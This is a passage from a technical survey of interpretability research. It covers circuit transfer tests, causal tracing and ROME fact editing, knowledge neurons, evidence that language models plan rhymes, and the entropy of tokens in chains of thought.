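The score of a circuit also depends on which connections the test leaves intact. Consider a small network with two attention heads, A and B, and an MLP called C. A sends its output to B, C and the final output. B sends its output to C and the final output, and C only to the final output. Suppose the algorithm selects three of these six edges:

| Edge | Selected | Intact when scoring by edge | Intact when scoring by source |
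|---|---|---|---|
| A to B | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A to C | No | No | Yes |
| A to output | No | No | Yes |
| B to C | No | No | Yes |
| B to output | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| C to output | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Edge-level scoring keeps only the selected edges, while source-level scoring keeps all of a component's outgoing edges if the algorithm selected at least one of them. Here, A, B and C each have a selected outgoing edge, so all six edges stay and the test runs the full network. If the right answer depends on C receiving information from A, the circuit fails under edge-level scoring but gets a perfect score under source-level scoring.

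The effect on the strict core was large, especially in the biggest model:

| Model | Full model | Full circuits, by edge | Strict core, by edge | Strict core, by source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.51 |
| 160M | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| 410M | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.51 | 0.99 |
| 1B | 0.99 | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 |
| 1.4B | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0.97 |

The core's accuracy was 0.51 to 0.99 when scored by source but only 0.12 to 0.62 when scored by edge. Someone who used only source-level scores would probably also conclude that the bands share a mechanism, but they would attribute that mechanism to a set of edges that is only about 12% accurate in the largest model.

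### Two known mechanisms, and a second task

Finding no specialisation means little unless the method can detect it when it exists. To check this, the researchers trained ten small transformers on a task with two rules, where the first token of the prompt indicates which rule applies. Under one rule, the model finds an earlier occurrence of the prompt's last word and copies the word that followed it. Under the other, it ignores the earlier words and answers from a memorised table.

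Seven models learned both rules, and ablation confirmed that six of them used different parts for each rule. In one of these, ablating the attention heads after the first layer reduced copying accuracy from 100% to zero without affecting the memorised rule. Ablating the MLPs in the same layers reduced accuracy on the memorised rule to 20% and barely affected copying.

In these six models, circuits for the same rule shared 79% of their combined edges, while circuits for different rules shared only 21%. The edges outside the core did not help with the other rule. The method can therefore distinguish between mechanisms, at least when they are as clearly separated as attention and MLPs.

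Transfer tests can also find differences in a pretrained model. *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* reports that in Llama-3.1-8B, circuits for variants of a task transferred in both directions, in one direction or not at all. In a one-way case, the circuit for problems with three operands also worked on problems with two, but not the reverse.

Bayat Makou and colleagues repeated their main tests on subject-verb agreement, using prompts such as "The curtains near the scaffold", after which the model should prefer "are" to "is". They extracted another 75 circuits and compared three bands with matched word lengths. Between 94% and 99% of the benefit of the non-core edges transferred between bands, and edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered almost all of the circuits' accuracy. The 410-million-parameter model was the only one whose circuits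 had a statistically significant advantage, of 1.9 points, on the band they were extracted from.

Circuits for rare nouns were not consistently larger in this task, and the transfer asymmetry reversed in four of the five models. This supports the explanation based on circuit size. The researchers did not repeat the patching experiment or the source-level scoring for agreement.

### One mechanism or several pathways

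In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) interpret similar results in almost the opposite way. They searched GPT-2 for indirect-object circuits and penalised each search for reusing edges from an earlier one. Two of the resulting circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 edges, each scored the right name above the other every time, even with all other edges set to zero. The circuits shared only 96 edges, about 4% of their combined total. Chen and colleagues conclude that a model can have many distinct mechanisms for one task, all of them part of its normal operation.

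The two groups partly disagree about whether to count mechanisms by their edges or by what they do. But there is also reason to doubt that Chen's second circuit works as an independent pathway in the normal model. Removing the first circuit removes only 96 of the second circuit's edges, yet accuracy falls to 46%, about what guessing between two names would give. Either the second circuit needs those 96 edges, or it works only when much of the rest of the model is inactive. Restoring the 96 edges and testing again would help distinguish these explanations. Bayat Makou and colleagues leave open whether their models contain several independent pathways or the algorithm just finds different subsets of one.

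### What other units could still show

Word frequency does have an effect when the unit of analysis is the layer. Researchers can convert the residual stream after each layer into a prediction, as if that layer were the last, and see when the prediction settles. It settled later for rare words in all five models, and in the largest the delay was about 29% of the model's depth. Models may therefore use the same connections for rare and common words but need more layers to reach an answer for rare ones, though the cause of the delay is unknown.

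The transfer test could also have missed a small advantage at home. It had an 80% chance of detecting one only if the advantage was at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points, depending on the model. It did not test for specialisation at particular token positions or in features inside a component.

ACDC keeps or deletes an edge at every position at once, so if two bands used the same edge at different positions, their circuits would still transfer perfectly. *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (Haklay, Orgad and colleagues, 2025) shows how adding an edge's scores across positions can hide its importance. An edge that scores +10 at one position and −9 at another gets a total of 1, although it matters at both, while an edge that scores 2 at each of ten positions gets 20. In GPT-2's indirect-object task, preventing this cancellation changed 17% of the edges ranked in the top 1%, whereas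 changing only the data sample changed 4%. On a task about completing years, deciding separately at each position which edges to keep gave circuits with similar faithfulness and far fewer edges.

Bayat Makou and colleagues did not rerun their search this way, but they estimated each edge's importance at each of the five repeated words. For shared edges, the pattern of importance across positions had an average cosine similarity of 0.981 to 0.995 within a band and 0.978 to 0.990 between bands, so any specialisation at these positions is probably small.

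The comparison has a bigger gap at the earlier positions. The corrupted prompt is identical to the original until the words begin to repeat, so replacing an edge's value before that point changes nothing. But the previous-token head writes its record at the target, which is in this earlier part of the prompt. This step therefore stays intact whichever edges a circuit contains, and the comparison can't show whether it differs between rare and common words. This may also partly explain why the circuits did worse when the replacement values were zeros or averages, which do disturb the earlier positions. Corrupting the first appearance of the five words instead would test this step.

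Features could reveal differences too, since an edge between two components can carry different signals on different prompts, as in the indirect-object circuit. But features vary between training runs. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) examined transcoders for one layer of Google's Gemma 3 4B. In a dictionary of a million features, only about 22,000 reappeared with a different seed. That is close to the layer's number of neurons, which is 20,480 if positive and negative activations count separately. In most settings tested, more than half of the reappearing features corresponded to neurons.

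Rare words may be especially hard to study using features, because their features might behave like the rarely firing, unstable ones that Gerasimov and colleagues found. A feature-level version of the copying study would therefore need several dictionaries as well as the several draws of prompts that a study of neurons would need.

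## Where facts are stored: single layers and groups of layers

In the copying task, the model finds the answer in the prompt. To complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle", it must instead get the answer from its weights. Different researchers have located such facts in a range of layers, in a handful of neurons, or along routes that skip some layers.

### Tracing the Space Needle

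Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing, a form of patching that repairs a damaged run. They used GPT-2 XL, which has 48 layers, and ran it three times on each prompt:

1. In the clean run, they stored the model's activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they added random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle". The noise was three times as large as the normal variation in embeddings, so the model usually lost the answer.
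3. In the restoration run, they added the noise again but put back one stored activation, at one token and one layer.

The effect of that activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

Across 1,000 facts that the model completed correctly, the right answer had an average probability of 27.0% in the clean run and 8.5% in the corrupted run. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token, such as the "le" of "Needle", helped most at layer 15. This raised the probability by 8.7 percentage points, nearly half of what the noise had removed.

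The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything that earlier layers have added, so this peak doesn't show which layer supplied the fact. Meng and colleagues therefore restored MLP outputs instead. Single MLPs had negligible effects, so they restored ten neighbouring MLPs at a time and plotted each result near the middle of its window. The largest effect, 6.6 percentage points, is plotted at layer 17 but came from restoring layers 13 to 22 together. Restoring attention outputs in the same way at this token gave only 1.6 points.

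"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" concludes that MLPs in a range of middle layers recall facts while the model processes the subject's last token, and that attention later copies the MLPs' combined output to the end of the prompt. The paper also conjectures that any of these layers could store any fact.

### How a window can create a peak

Suppose a model has seven layers, and we restore three neighbouring layers at a time. If their effects simply add up, the results are:

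| Layer | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three layers matter equally | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Window centred on this layer | – | 1 | 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | – |
| One layer matters | 0 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Window centred on this layer | – | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 | – |

Windowing makes the plateau in the first case look like a peak at layer 4, because only the window centred there covers all three important layers, and it makes the real peak in the second case look like a plateau.

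In *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, Zhang and Nanda (2023) tested in GPT-2 XL whether the effects of restoring single MLP layers add up to the effect of restoring them together. They summed the single-layer effects over each window of layers and compared the highest sum with the highest effect of restoring a whole window at once. The highest joint effect was 1.40 times the highest sum for windows of three layers, 1.75 times for five and 1.59 times for ten. The single-layer effects had only a weak peak, near layer 15.

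Some of this excess may come from measuring probabilities. Suppose the noise lowers the log-odds of "Seattle" to −3 and restoring any one of three layers adds 1. Restoring one layer then raises the probability from 4.7% to 11.9%, or 7.2 points, so the three separate gains sum to about 21.5 points. Restoring all three raises it to 50%, a gain of 45.3 points, even though the layers do not interact. But the joint effect was typically at least 20% larger than the sum of the separate effects on other measures too, including logit differences, so the use of probabilities is unlikely to explain all of the excess. Zhang and Nanda suggest that neighbouring layers may complete a computation together, or that restoring all of them keeps corrupted information out of the window.

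The peak also depended on how the researchers damaged the prompt. When they replaced the subject with a similar one, such as "The Eiffel Tower" with "The Colosseum", the peak near layer 16 largely disappeared. Across window sizes, noise produced peaks two to five times as high as replacement did. Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise puts the model into states that never occur with ordinary text. Replacement also leaves more information intact, since the Colosseum is another famous building, so the restored layers may have less to contribute.

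Even the importance of the subject's last token depended on the measure. When subjects were swapped, the last token's total effect was 4.33 times that of the subject's middle tokens measured by probability, but only 1.22 times measured by logit difference.

### Editing a fact

Meng and colleagues also tested their account by editing weights. Their method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), treats the second weight matrix $W$ of one MLP as a memory. The matrix turns a key, which is the pattern of neuron activations at the subject's last token, into a value, which is the vector that the MLP adds to the stream. To move the Space Needle to Paris, ROME searches for a value $v_*$ that makes the model answer "Paris", then changes the matrix so that the Space Needle's key $k_*$ retrieves it. In the simplest case, the new matrix is

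$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,k_*^{\top}}{k_*^{\top}k_*}$$

Multiplying the edited matrix by $k_*$ gives $v_*$, while any key at right angles to $k_*$ retrieves the same value as before. The full method also accounts for overlap between $k_*$ and other keys. On one benchmark, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

*Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) tested, one fact at a time, whether edits work better at layers with larger tracing effects, as they should if tracing shows where a fact is stored. The study took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, traced each with windows of five MLPs, and edited each at nine layers. Each edit's score was the share of the possible rise in the new answer's probability that it achieved. The correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's usual choice for this model,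 and close to zero at most layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to only 94.8%.

The 94.7% probably overstates how much the choice of layer matters. The average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, so most of the variance probably comes from failures there. Such high scores also leave little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues reached the same conclusion when they scored edits on paraphrases and when they used other editing methods. Across five versions of the editing task, tracing explained at most an additional 3.2% of the variance. The link between tracing results and editing success was strongest when they trained the model to give the right answer to a noised prompt, a task that closely resembles causal tracing.

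Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." This is plausible because layers add their outputs to the residual stream. If three layers each add 1 to the score for "Seattle", an edit that makes another layer add 10 to the score for "Paris" will change the answer without changing those three layers. ROME also chooses $v_*$ to produce the new answer, so a successful edit shows that a layer can control the answer but not that it stored the old one. Yet *Beyond Memorization* (2025) reports that medical edits to Llama models worked best in layers 4 to 8 and concludes from this that medical knowledge is mainly stored in shallower layers.

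Tracing and editing agree better on average. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) studied models that fill in blanked-out tokens instead of writing from left to right. In these models, both methods pointed to early and middle MLPs at the subject's last token. As with Robinson's census data, agreement between averages doesn't guarantee agreement in individual cases.

Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) argue in *Mechanistic Unlearning* that localisation can still help if researchers look for the parts of a model that store a fact. Methods that measure only the effect on the output may select parts that deliver the answer, and editing those parts leaves the stored information intact. For facts about athletes, Guo and colleagues instead trained probes to read each athlete's sport at every layer, then fine-tuned only the MLPs in the layers where the probes' accuracy rose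 quickly.

The resulting edits held up better on multiple-choice questions and when the researchers retrained the edited model on half of the original facts to see whether the other half returned. Edits to parts chosen by output-based methods, including causal tracing, often did no better than updating the whole model. This is good evidence that localisation can make edits more durable, but Guo and colleagues changed a group of MLPs, so it isn't evidence that facts are stored in a single layer.

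### Knowledge neurons

Other researchers looked for facts in units smaller than a layer. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers*, Dai, Dong and colleagues (2021) gave BERT, an older model that fills in blanks, prompts such as "The capital of Ireland is ___". They used integrated gradients to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributed to the right answer, and kept the neurons that scored highly on most wordings of the same fact.

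"Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers" reports an average of 4.13 "knowledge neurons" per fact, out of 36,864. Setting these neurons to zero lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 29%, and doubling their activations raised it by 31%. Two facts about the same relation, such as the capitals of two countries, shared an average of 1.23 of these neurons, while facts about different relations shared almost none.

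The number of neurons per fact is small partly because Dai and colleagues adjusted the cut-off for each relation until the average was between two and five. The effect is also modest, since a 29% relative drop would take a probability of 0.50 to about 0.36. Most of the neurons were in BERT's top layers, whereas causal tracing pointed to the middle layers of GPT-2 XL. The two studies used different models and measured at different tokens. Dai's group examined the blank, where the answer appears, while the peak in Meng's study was at the end of the subject.

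In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu, Liu and colleagues applied the same search to grammar. In BERT, they found the same neuron for every noun paired with "these" or "those", and another for most nouns paired with "this" or "that". Grammar therefore localised to neurons about as well as facts did. But suppressing the neurons reversed at most 5.2% of the model's choices between a correct and an incorrect form. Suppressing the plural neuron also lowered the probability of "scattered", which often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Niu and colleagues concluded that such neurons store patterns of word use, not knowledge.

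ROME showed similar limits in tests. After an edit that made Rome the capital of Canada, GPT-2 XL still completed "Ottawa is the capital of" with "Canada". After another edit, it recommended a lawyer for a toothache but still a dentist for tooth pain. These failures show that ROME does not change everything a person would infer from the new fact. They are weaker evidence against localisation, because a model could store a fact separately for each direction or wording.

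### Counting features across layers

The layer can also be too small a unit. A feature written to the residual stream at layer 10 may still be readable at layer 25. Researchers who train a separate sparse autoencoder for each layer would count this feature 16 times. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) instead trained one autoencoder on the activations from every layer, so that the feature could be counted once, as active at 16 layers. In larger models, features tended to be active at more layers.

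*Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025) instead keeps the dictionaries separate and matches their entries by comparing directions. It cites evidence that most residual-stream features change relatively little between layers. *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) describes a collection with 256 SAEs for Llama-3.1-8B alone, trained separately for each layer and sublayer. Adding up their entries would probably greatly overstate the number of different features. Similarly, finding a fact's feature at layer 25 doesn't show that layer 25 retrieved the fact.

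### Layers that many edits share and routes that facts need

Recent work gives little support to the idea that each fact is stored in a single layer. *KnowledgeDebugger* (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's location to a different layer for each of three wordings: layer 16 for "The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of", layer 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of", and layer 20 for a sentence about Paris's "most iconic structure". *Distributed Multi-Layer Editing for Rule-Level Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar spread for general rules in GPT-J. Formulas and verbal descriptions of the rules had their largest effects in layers 2 to 4, and instances of the rules had theirs in layers 13 to 15.

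Researchers still use causal tracing to choose where to edit, but they often choose a group of layers rather than a single layer. *Circuit-Diff* (2026) edits layers 3 to 10 of Gemma-2-2B, and *Moir* (2026) chooses the run of neighbouring layers with the largest total effect.

In *Golden Layers and Where to Find Them*, Datta, Liu and Chhabra (2026) compared editing every fact at the same layer with editing each fact at whichever layer worked best for it. In GPT-2 XL, the best fixed layer scored 0.999 on one benchmark, compared with 1.000 for the best layer per fact. On another, they scored 0.826 and 0.890, and the layer chosen by causal tracing scored 0.689. Tracing was still better than choosing at random. The best fixed layers were similar across datasets but differed between the three models tested. Where editing works best therefore seems to depend mainly on the model, so it is a poor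 guide to where any particular fact is stored.

In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) asked which layers must process the subject before the model can answer. One of their prompts is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is". They first found the earliest layer after which they could freeze the activations for Merkel's name and still get "German". Then they looked for layers they could skip. For example, they might feed the embedding of her name directly into layer 4, and that layer's output directly into layer 8. The skipped layers received activations from the same prompt about Bill Gates.

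They tested 2,000 facts in each of two models:

| | LLaMA 3.1 8B (32 layers) | Qwen3 8B (36 layers) |
|---|---|---|
| Average layer where the route ends | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Average steps, including the embedding | 5.9 | 8.0 |
| Routes that skip at least one layer | 33.1% | 78.6% |
| Facts with an alternative route | 80.1% | 82.7% |
| Average layer where the alternative ends | 13.9 | 18.1 |

Most facts therefore needed several layers, though "non-contiguous" describes Qwen much better than LLaMA. The number of steps doesn't show how many layers store part of a fact, because some layers may only convert the activations into a form that later layers can use. The alternative routes appeared when the researchers let the search continue into later layers, and it's unclear whether the models use them in normal runs. The routes' depth also depended on the test, with LLaMA's ending at layer 17.7 on average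 when the skipped layers received a copy of Merkel's earlier activations instead of those for Gates.

Hochman and colleagues propose that an edit works if it changes a necessary step, whether or not the fact is stored there. If so, edits should succeed more often at layers on a fact's route than at layers the route skips. The GPT-J results cast doubt on this as a full explanation, since ROME scored above 96% even at layer 25 of 28, probably long after the model had retrieved the fact. However, Hochman and colleagues did not map routes in GPT-J. *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit* (2026) still lists where factual knowledge is stored, and how it is distributed across layers and components, among the field's open problems.

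## Planning a rhyme: testing a claim about foresight at several units

A model completing "The Space Needle is in the city of" needs the fact for its next word, but a model writing the second line of a rhyming couplet doesn't need a rhyme until the end of the line. It could write one word at a time and look for a rhyme when it gets there, which researchers call improvising, or it could choose the rhyme first and write towards it. Lindsey and colleagues reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku chooses the rhyme first.

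### The carrot couplet

The researchers' main example starts with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," which Claude continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". They computed an attribution graph for the word "rabbit", using a cross-layer transcoder with 30 million features. Important parts of the graph were at the newline token between the two lines, where features for "rabbit" and "habit" were active before Claude had written any of the second line. The researchers had expected to find improvisation, with features for the rhyme and the meaning combining at the end of the line.

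The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so the researchers tested it by changing these features in Claude itself. Suppressing the "rabbit" and "habit" features and adding one for "green" changed the final word only when they did this at the newline. The "rabbit" features also promoted comparisons such as "like a" in the middle of the line. With those features suppressed, Claude could write "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. The researchers sampled the second line 500 times per experiment to estimate how often each ending occurred.

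They also added features for "rabbit" and "green" in 25 randomly chosen poems, and Claude ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", Claude's original line was "Illuminating the peaceful night". With the "green" feature, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green", which doesn't rhyme but leads naturally to its last word. One of the published successes for "rabbit" ends in "a timid hare", so the features may represent the animal as much as the word.

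### Three claims about planning

"Planning" can refer to three different claims here, and each needs evidence at a different unit.

| Claim | Evidence needed | Unit |
|---|---|---|
| The model's activations contain the future word early | A probe can predict the word from them | One token position |
| That early representation causes the word | Changing the representation changes the word | A feature or direction at that position |
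| It also shapes the words in between | Changing it produces a line that leads to the new word | The whole line |

*Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the second forward planning and the third backward planning, and requires both. The first is too weak because a probe can often predict what a model will write even when the model has no plan. If a model is writing 0, 2, 4, 6, its next few numbers are easy to predict, but it only has to keep adding 2.

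The second claim can also be true without the third. A model might store a rhyming sound at the newline but not use it until the last word. Changing the stored sound would then change the rhyme, even though the sound had not influenced the earlier words in the line.

### Information that a probe finds and the model ignores

*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) tested the first two claims in three families of open models, Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3, with up to 70 billion parameters. Ma and Rui trained linear probes to predict the last word of the second line from the activations at one position. In the largest model of each family, probes were clearly more accurate at the newline than at the first token of the second line. In Gemma-3, this gap grew from 11 percentage points in the smallest model to 38 in the largest. In ordinary text, probes predicting eight tokens ahead did no better than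 guessing from word frequencies.

This evidence suggests, but does not establish, that the three largest models all plan at the newline. Ma and Rui then patched in activations from a prompt with a different rhyme word, such as "fear" instead of "fright", and counted how often the second line rhymed with the new word. The table shows the results of patching every layer at one position.

| Model | Patched at the last word of the first line | Patched at the newline |
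|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3.1 70B | 75% | 2% |
| Gemma-3 12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 85% | 67% |

Only Gemma-3 27B relied on the newline. The other models took the rhyme from the rhyme word, although the newline also contained information about the rhyme. The result for Gemma-3 27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, but its newline effect is far larger than any other model's.

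Within that model, the size of the unit mattered again. Replacing the output of any single attention head at the newline had no measurable effect, and replacing the three heads that attended most strongly to the rhyme word had almost none. Replacing the top five together produced the new rhyme 46% of the time. When Ma and Rui changed only what those five heads carried from the rhyme word to the newline, the model produced the new rhyme 57% of the time.

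The high percentages in the middle column are not good evidence of planning. Patching "fear" over "fright" in the early layers is almost the same as editing the prompt, and an improvising model would also rhyme with the new word. The prompts also included the first three words of the second line, so this experiment is of little use for testing whether a model chooses earlier words to lead up to its rhyme.

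### Whether the line leads to its rhyme

Maar, Paperno and colleagues (2026), in *What's the plan?*, reached a much broader conclusion, that all 23 open models they tested plan, including models with only 1 billion parameters. They changed the rhyme by adding a steering vector at one token:

$$s = 1.5\,(\bar{x}_{\text{new}} - \bar{x}_{\text{old}})$$

Here $\bar{x}_{\text{new}}$ is the average activation at that token over 85 first lines with the new rhyme, and $\bar{x}_{\text{old}}$ is the corresponding average for the old rhyme. Steering at the last word of the first line worked in every model, though less well in the models that were weakest at rhyming. Steering at the newline had a pronounced effect only in Gemma2 9B and Gemma3 27B.

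Steering at the last word has the same weakness as patching there, so the case for planning in most of these models depends on a test of whole lines. The researchers removed the first line of each couplet and the last word of the second, such as "trick" in "And stood for years, enduring every trick", then had the model write a new ending. If the model had written the line towards the rhyme, the remaining words should still make that rhyme more likely. In every model, the new ending had the original rhyme more often than chance. Lines written under steering ended in the rhyme they were steered towards about as often as ordinary lines ended in their original rhyme when the model rewrote their endings in this way.

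This is good evidence that the lines suit their rhymes, but some of the effect could come from the lines' topic. A first line ending in "night" may lead to a second line about darkness, which could suggest "light" without any planning. Steering helps rule this out because the first line stays the same, but the steering vector could carry some of the topic too. Comparing first lines that share a topic but end in different rhymes would be a cleaner test.

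Hanna and Ameisen found little backward planning in couplets by Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. Using 985 first lines, they suppressed transcoder features for the original rhyme and boosted features for another. In the larger models, about 40% of the second lines took the new rhyme, compared with a normal rhyming rate of about 60% in the largest. They then removed the last word from both the original and the steered lines and had the model complete them while still steering it towards the new rhyme. The model produced that rhyme about equally often in both cases, so the steered lines didn't seem to lead to it any better than the original lines did.

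Their attribution graphs suggest why. Near the end of the second line, features that detect that the line is about to end make the model attend back to the end of the first line and retrieve the rhyming sound. The rhyme therefore has little influence until much of the line is written.

Both groups studied Qwen3 models, so their disagreement probably comes from their methods. Hanna and Ameisen's rules for identifying rhyme features missed many of them, while the other group's steering vector includes every average difference between two sets of lines. That group also kept steering during the final test, which could have produced the new rhyme regardless of the earlier words. Running the deleted-first-line test on its steered lines would show how much the continued steering matters.

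The open models also seem to plan for a sound more than for a particular word. When Maar and colleagues steered towards "night" or "light" specifically, the word's probability changed by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma2 9B and 50 in Gemma3 27B. In the larger Qwen3 models, Hanna and Ameisen did find some features for specific words, such as one for "night" that was active before the model wrote "in the night". But these features appeared in only a small minority of couplets and seemed to prepare a short phrase rather than a whole line.

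### Improvised rhymes and planned code

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) gave the carrot prompt to Gemma-2-2B, which continued "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." They counted an SAE feature as planning if its direction promoted a future word and if suppressing it earlier in the text removed that word and changed both the next token and at least one later token before the word. No features met both criteria. Those promoting "habit" affected the output only immediately before the word appeared, so the researchers concluded that the model had improvised.

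But the method could miss a plan that the model stored only as a sound, or one that the SAEs failed to capture.

The same model did appear to plan in some programming tasks. In one, it had to sort a list of pairs by their second item. Before the model wrote the comma after "sorted(marks", a feature was promoting the "1" it would need to select the second item. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead, and the program failed its test.

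Of 60 programming tasks that the model could solve, the method classified 13 as planned and 11 as improvised, and left the other 36 unclassified because the results were unclear. In some unclear cases, the future token already appeared in the prompt, so the feature might have represented that earlier occurrence. In others, suppressing the features produced nonsense. With so many tasks unclassified, the 13-to-11 split is a poor estimate of how often the model plans.

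### Planning one word ahead

Backward planning is easier to find when the model has to look only slightly ahead. Hanna and Ameisen used prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model should choose "an" because "accountant" comes next. Qwen3 14B chose "an" in more than 80% of cases that required it, while the two smallest models always chose "a". Features for the planned noun were active before the model wrote the article, and setting them to zero made "an" less likely.

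Maar and colleagues found a similar effect in all 23 of their models. Steering from an answer such as "eye" towards "heart" made the models use "an" less and "a" more. In another test, they asked Gemma3 27B how many keys were left after 4 of 7 were lost. Steering towards an answer of 1 made it write "is" in 93% of samples and "1" in 58%. When they added "is" to the prompt instead of steering, the model never answered "1", so the steering had changed more than the verb. This prompt was unusually favourable, since steering changed the number to 1 in only 9% of cases across all the test questions whose answer was 3.

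### What attribution graphs leave open

Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they studied. In the others, Claude may have improvised, or the transcoder may have lacked the right features. The successful injections show that Claude can write towards a word placed at the newline, but not how often it places one there itself, so they don't settle which explanation is right. Patching the full newline activation from one poem into another, as Ma and Rui did in open models, would avoid relying on the transcoder's dictionary.

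The graphs' error nodes also leave gaps. Lindsey and colleagues gained satisfying insight from only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and they describe their published examples as a biased sample of successes. The fixed attention patterns are a particular drawback for couplets, because attending back to the first line is central to how Qwen3 finds its rhymes.

Even the features' labels can make a model's mechanism look neater than it is. When Lindsey, Ameisen and colleagues replicated attribution graphs in open models, the models appeared to predict a word that rhymes with "bent" using features for words ending in "-nt", "-en" and even "-es", along with dedicated "-ent" features. The researchers couldn't tell whether the models combine these rough cues or the transcoder had split one rhyme feature into several. To find a general procedure for writing couplets, researchers would also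 need to compare the graphs of many prompts.

None of these studies traced a rhyme plan through individual neurons. Arora's results on subject-verb agreement suggest that such a trace could work, and it would show whether the early rhyme candidates appear without a transcoder.

The claim that Claude planned its rhyme in the carrot couplet is well supported, because changing a few features at the newline changed both the last word of the next line and the words leading up to it. It is uncertain how often Claude plans rhymes in other poems, and researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the experiment because the model's weights are not public.

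## Chains of thought: tokens, sentences, paragraphs and repeated samples

A reasoning model may write thousands of tokens before its answer. Researchers have ranked the tokens, sentences and paragraphs of this text by how much they matter, and have reached different conclusions. They disagree partly because they use different units and partly because they mean different things by "matter", since a passage can steer the reasoning or contain a result that the answer needs.

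### Tokens at which the model could go either way

Work on tokens usually starts from entropy, a measure of how uncertain the model is before it writes each one:

$$H_t = -\sum_v p_t(v)\log p_t(v)$$

Here $p_t(v)$ is the probability of token $v$ at position $t$. The entropy is 0 if one token has probability 1, and about 0.69 if two tokens each have probability 0.5.

Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, had Qwen3-8B solve problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and measured the entropy of over a million tokens. More than half had an entropy below 0.01, and only 20% were above 0.672. The words with the highest average entropy were mostly connectives and openings such as "wait", "however", "thus" and "suppose". Word endings, code fragments and parts of formulas had the lowest. The researchers call the high-entropy tokens "forking tokens" because the choice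 of token at these points can change the direction of the reasoning.

They tested this idea in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts problems and training makes the successful attempts more likely. Normally every token contributes to the update. When they used only the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy, Qwen3-8B performed about as well as it did with all tokens, and Qwen3-32B scored 7.71 and 11.04 points higher on two years of AIME. Training on the other 80% gave much worse results, so the forks seem to supply most of the useful training signal.

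It is less clear what the model is undecided about at a fork. Papamichalis and Ruane (2026), in *What Does Chain-of-Thought Entropy Measure?*, split the entropy at each position into three parts:

$$H = H_b(s) + s\,H^{S} + (1-s)\,H^{C}$$

The model writes a connective or formatting token with probability $s$, and $H_b(s)$ is the uncertainty about whether it will. $H^S$ is the uncertainty about which one it writes if it does, and $H^C$ is the uncertainty about the content if it doesn't. Suppose that at one position the model writes a connective half the time, with four equally likely options, and otherwise always writes the same content word. The entropy is $0.69 + 0.5 \times 1.39 + 0$, or 1.39. At another position it never writes a connective but has three equally likely numbers to choose from, which gives 1.10. The first position ranks higher, even though its content is certain.

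In models trained heavily on mathematics or on other models' reasoning, uncertainty about connectives accounted for 26% to 41% of the top fifth of positions, compared with at most 3% in GPT-2 and Pythia. But the choice of connective can also reflect a choice of strategy. In one reasoning model, Papamichalis and Ruane found that the connective gave substantial information about the first content word after it, as expected if "wait" and "so" lead to different continuations.

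### Numbers that the answer needs

In pruning experiments, researchers delete most of a finished trace, give the rest back to the model and ask for the answer immediately. *Demystifying Entropy-based Selection for Chain-of-Thought Compression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) did this with six models, choosing what to keep by entropy or at random.

Selecting whole sentences by the average entropy of their tokens, whether high or low, was not significantly better than selecting them at random. On AIME problems, with at least half of the trace removed, random sentences preserved 78% to 90% of the accuracy of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, low-entropy sentences 40% to 79%, and high-entropy sentences 60% to 89%. Averaging may be part of the reason, because it can hide a fork among low-entropy tokens. A sentence with one fork at an entropy of 2 and nineteen tokens at 0.01 has an average of only 0.11.

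Keeping low-entropy single tokens helped only in mathematics, because numbers tend to have low entropy. Without the numbers, the low-entropy tokens did worse than random ones. Keeping only the numbers didn't work well either, because a bare string of digits is hard to read. But when the researchers also patched in the activations that those tokens had in the full trace, 10% to 20% of the tokens almost restored the original accuracy on AIME.

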